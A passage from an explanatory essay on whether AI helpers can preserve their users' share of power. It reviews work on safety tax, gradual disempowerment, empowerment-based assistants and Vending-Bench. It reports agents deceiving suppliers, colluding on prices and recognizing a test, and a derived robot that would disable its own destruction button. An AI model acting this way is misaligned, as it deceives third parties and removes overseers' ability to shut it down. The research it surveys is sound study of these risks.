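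Researchers have begun to measure something like this tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work where safety training weakened reasoning, and other work where training on reasoning made models less safe. It also lists remedies, such as keeping the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning frozen while it undergoes safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss is unavoidable.

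These results give some support to Christiano's hope that the tax can be small. But the safety training in *SAVeR²* is about how models respond to malicious requests. A model could refuse to explain how to make a bomb, score as well as before on a mathematics test, and still be worse than an unaligned rival at gaining influence for its user.

Some readers of Christiano's essay thought his list of failures refuted his conclusion. A commenter under *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post about the different meanings of "strategy-stealing", would have ended the essay by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and not worth any more time. The commenter's reasons include wars and pandemics, which hurt people more than machines, and the laws, customs and quarrels that get in people's way. The post itself describes the assumption as practically impossible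 to make true, but still a useful way to think about competition.

The two sides agree about most of the individual failures and differ mainly over what the assumption is for. Christiano uses it to set a target for alignment research, which is that the AI itself shouldn't put people at a disadvantage. On that view, a weak government is a real problem, but not one that an alignment method has to solve. His critics want to know whether people will keep their share of influence, and for that question a weak government matters as much as a badly designed AI. The critics seem right about the forecast, but that doesn't make the target a bad one. Another commenter thought that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their 99%, but had trouble seeing how the world would get there.

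Even without an alignment tax, good values might be at a disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI, but that human values needn't be. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. An AI could similarly earn money and fight battles for its user, then hand over what it gains. This is close to what Taylor had in mind.

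Carlsmith worries most about value systems he compares to locusts, which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip AI wouldn't want to do this, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips, so it would have good reason to sign a treaty against such waste. A treaty doesn't help with locusts, because they want to burn galaxies. One commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, so doing nothing about locusts might lose around 20% of the future's value.

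A less exotic threat is that people gradually lose influence over economies and governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people's work. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumers, who get most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose to firms that let AI decide. People might keep getting richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, and the share is what matters under Taylor's premise.

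Copying rivals wouldn't help most people much here, because it preserves their share of the things they own, and many people own little apart from their ability to work. If the user with 5 units to spend on solar panels earned them as wages, they will have nothing to divide between green and blue once the wages stop.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out meaningful opposition as society slides toward catastrophe. He expects people to organize, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major upheaval before it arrives. This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do explain that opposition might fail because companies enriched by AI could use the money to influence politicians and the public. If opposition succeeds,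 it will probably be through laws or strikes, not by copying what the companies were doing.

### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano writes at the end of his essay that, in practice, a large coalition of humans doesn't have to rely on strategy-stealing, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. People who hold 99% of the world's resources don't need to make their own plague if they can shut down the laboratory that is making one. But a majority that wants to forbid something has to agree on what is bad, so it needs to know more about its own values than a majority that only copies others' strategies.

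Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much of this, at least against locusts, and he finds it frightening. It could mean banning certain kinds of AI or limiting who may settle in space, and whoever enforces the rules might become a tyrant or prevent any further progress. Those are also losses of flexible influence that people may not be able to undo.

Some of the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development would apply this approach to the companies themselves. A developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, whereas a law can slow its rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, outlined a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and has delayed pretraining its next model, an early stage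 of building it, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that a wait has so little effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years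 and the American lead is much shorter.

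## Experiments with assistants that are not told the user's goals

Several research groups have built AI assistants that try to help a person without knowing what the person wants. Their work is relevant to one part of Taylor's claim, that an AI can measure and increase a person's power without knowing the person's goals. The groups didn't set out to test the claim, and most of their experiments take place in small simulated worlds with no money to gather and no rival to copy.

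### Ranking options by power

There is a formal reason to doubt that a helper AI can gather resources for users without knowing their values. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An option that lets you do everything another does, and more, gives you at least as good a chance of getting what you want, whatever that is. Having extra money comes close to being such an option, though Tarsney notes that treating money as useful for every goal involves quite a bit of idealization. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

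Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof uses a pair of options like those facing a worker whose employer will assign them to one of four cities by lottery. The worker can either remove one city, leaving the other three with equal chances, or name a favourite, raising its chance to one half and leaving the others with one sixth each.

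A worker who would be happy in every city but one should strike that city off, which guarantees a good posting. Naming a favourite would leave a one-in-six chance of the bad one. A worker who would be happy in only one city should name it, because that gives a one-in-two chance of getting it, compared with one in three after striking off another city. The two options offer different kinds of power, like the green and blue panels in Taylor's example, and an assistant can't tell which is better for the worker without knowing something about what the worker wants.

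Tarsney allows an exception for near-absolute power. Someone who can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is better placed than almost anyone else, whatever their goals. The exception doesn't help an assistant much if its user is one of many people competing for influence and can only make modest gains.

### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, get a number for every situation by counting the goals a person could reach. A goal is any set of states of the world that somebody might want. For each goal on a list, the AI estimates *C*, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they had it, marked down for delay. The person's power is then

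log₂ (sum of *C*² over all the goals on the list).

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve. Two goals they are certain to achieve add up to 2, which is 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 1, which is 0 bits.

The AI needs a model of how the world works and of how people behave when they have a given goal. For example, it has to know what you would do if you wanted coffee, but not whether you want coffee.

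Heitzig and Potham's method avoids Tarsney's result by putting the missing information into the list of goals. If the goals are to live in each of the four cities, then, ignoring delay, naming a favourite scores 4 × (½)² = 1 and striking a city off scores 4 × (⅓)² = 0.44. If the goals are to avoid each of the four cities, naming a favourite scores 4 × (⅚)² = 2.8 and striking a city off scores 4, which reverses the ranking. Heitzig and Potham require the list to cover every possible state of the world, but both of these lists cover every city, so the requirement doesn't determine which one to use. Whoever writes the list has to guess what people in general might want. This is much easier than guessing what one particular user wants, and they hope to draw the list from what language models have already learned about human goals.

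*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a simulation that tested an earlier version of the measure. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square, so it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the measure had few ways to fail in a world with one person and one door.

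The 2026 paper derives mathematically what such a robot would do in other simple situations. If people give the wrong order one time in ten, it would wait for an order and one confirmation before acting. It would avoid offering people more options than they can handle. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. So a robot that cares only about human power isn't fully corrigible. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping.

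The robot would usually split resources equally between people, because the formula gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. This guards against tyranny, but it makes the robot different from Taylor's helper, which works for one user. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI starts without knowing people's goals and, as it learns, gives more weight to the goals that seem more likely.

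### Empowerment

Most of the experiments use an older measure called *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions affect which future states occur. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, given how the person currently behaves. Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one thing by observing another.

Suppose a person in a hallway tries the left door half the time and the right door half the time. If both doors are locked, the person always stays in the hallway, and their effective empowerment is 0 bits. If an assistant unlocks both doors and they lead to different rooms, effective empowerment is 1 bit, because you can tell from the room which door the person chose. If both doors lead to the same room, it stays at 0 bits. Unlocking only one door also gives 1 bit, because the measure counts any distinct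 outcome, including staying in the hallway, whether or not anybody wants it.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of helping people this way, without inferring their goals. In one of its simulations, four blocks trap a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant can move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from their movements succeeded every time when it had two candidate goals and one was right. When the true goal wasn't among its candidates, it succeeded 55% of the time. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited next to the block forever, giving the assistant no further clues. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other assistant had two candidates that included the true goal. Goal inference seems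 to work best when the true goal is among the candidates, but increasing empowerment seems safer when it isn't.

The method of Du and colleagues did poorly in more crowded grids. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger worlds, and proved a theorem connecting it to what people want. If *E* is effective empowerment and *J* is the person's average reward over all possible goals, then for a sufficiently patient assistant

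√*E* ≤ (*β*/*e*) *J*,

where *β* measures how reliably the person chooses better actions and *e* is about 2.718. Higher empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely and that the person could eventually reach any state. The guarantee also covers only the average. A kitchen helper that made nine dishes easier and the tenth impossible might raise the average, which is no comfort to someone who wants the tenth.

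Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They compared its scores with those of an assistant that inferred the other cook's goals and one that moved at random.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred goals | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

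The empowerment assistant scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred goals was a weak baseline, since the random assistant did slightly better in the ring and much better in the cramped room. The empowerment assistant scored about 21%, 40% and 32% higher than the random one. The other cook was always a computer program, so the experiments didn't test how real people would get on with the assistant.

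The assistant also had more information about goals than the paper's title might suggest, because it learned from the cook's behaviour, which reflects the cook's goals. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it had learned to follow the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. In the hallway example, a person who always takes the left door has 0 bits of effective empowerment however many doors are open, so an assistant gains nothing by unlocking the right one. Relying on the person's behaviour makes the help more relevant, but it also means that the assistant may do nothing for options the person has never tried, including ones they would like if they knew about them.

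Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. People often use their power in ways that reduce it. A couple who have a child, for example, will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having one for that reason.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well and then write the wrong function, which the programmer has to fix. The researchers wanted theirs to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer had to make a decision.

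To train the assistant, the researchers cut programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation was. They kept the longest stretch of code whose probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write only that much. In their study of real programmers, the threshold was 1 in 16. Predictable code gives little information about what the rest of the program will do, so the programmer loses hardly any influence by leaving it to the assistant.

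Eighteen people tried the empowerment assistant and a standard one without knowing which was which. The researchers had capped the standard assistant's suggestions at 20 tokens, or pieces of words. Afterward, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the standard assistant's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333.

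These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the standard one. Since they accepted slightly fewer from the empowerment assistant, they seem to have liked it because it interrupted less and left less to clean up. More than nine in ten of its suggestions were still unwanted.

Ellis and colleagues also ran simulations in which another language model played the programmer. Their method raised the simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline that they had trained on code without choosing where to stop. All the problems in both the simulations and the study with people came from competitive programming, where tasks are clearly stated and programs are short.

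The assistant doesn't need a model of the individual programmer's goals, but it depends on a language model trained on so much code that it can predict what programmers usually want. A programmer with unusual aims would probably get worse help. If their program began like a common one, the assistant would keep offering to finish the common one.

### When helping one person hurts another

All these assistants help one person, except the one Heitzig and Potham designed for whole populations. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025, since revised) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulations, a user and a bystander walk around a five-by-five grid, each trying to reach a series of goals, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and measured how often the bystander ended up with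 less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Some assistants blocked the bystander's way. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, and the assistant left the bystander there.

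Freezing made the largest difference. The researchers think that the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements and gained less by preventing them. Inferring the user's goal therefore led to worse results for the bystander, though this may depend on how the researchers had the assistant predict the bystander's movements.

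Yang and colleagues also tested a joint objective, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user's assistant had taken power from the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. An assistant can't decide how many of the user's goals to give up for the bystander without knowing how much the user cares about the bystander. Many users would be appalled if their assistant froze other people, but they may not have thought to rule it out beforehand.

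### Agents told to make money

Companies have also tested AI agents on making money. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, made *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists complications such as hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The model doesn't know what the money is for, and it can run the business without that information.

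Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) shows that current models can gather resources for users fairly well without knowing their values. Starting with $500, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and its GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, Elon Musk's Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

The three newest of these models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of keeping quiet about duplicate shipments. The models were working for the owner, but their task didn't include the owner's scruples. Many shop owners would reject these methods, some of which could get an owner taken to court.

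In a version of the test called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which the models emailed one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four games and finished with about 40% of the combined money. The models had the same moves available, so the difference came from how well they used them. Taylor's symmetric games leave out this difference in skill.

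Deceiving a simulated supplier differs somewhat from deceiving a real one, particularly if the model suspects the supplier is fake. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model treated the bankruptcy as a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. So a low score may reflect suspicion more than lack of ability, and a model that cheats in a simulation might behave better or worse in a real shop.

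A model that can multiply its money in a simulation may still have trouble earning any from real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a real shop. In the first phase, Claude lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let Anthropic's employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, the companies used newer models and revised the instructions. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with their own businesses and compete for real profits. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

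None of these experiments tests whether a helper can protect its user's share of power while rival AI systems compete for the same resources over a long period. The assistants in the empowerment studies have no AI rivals. Vending-Bench Arena makes AI systems compete, but only for a simulated year at a single location. It measures how much money each model makes, not whether an owner could control the money or would approve of how the model got it.
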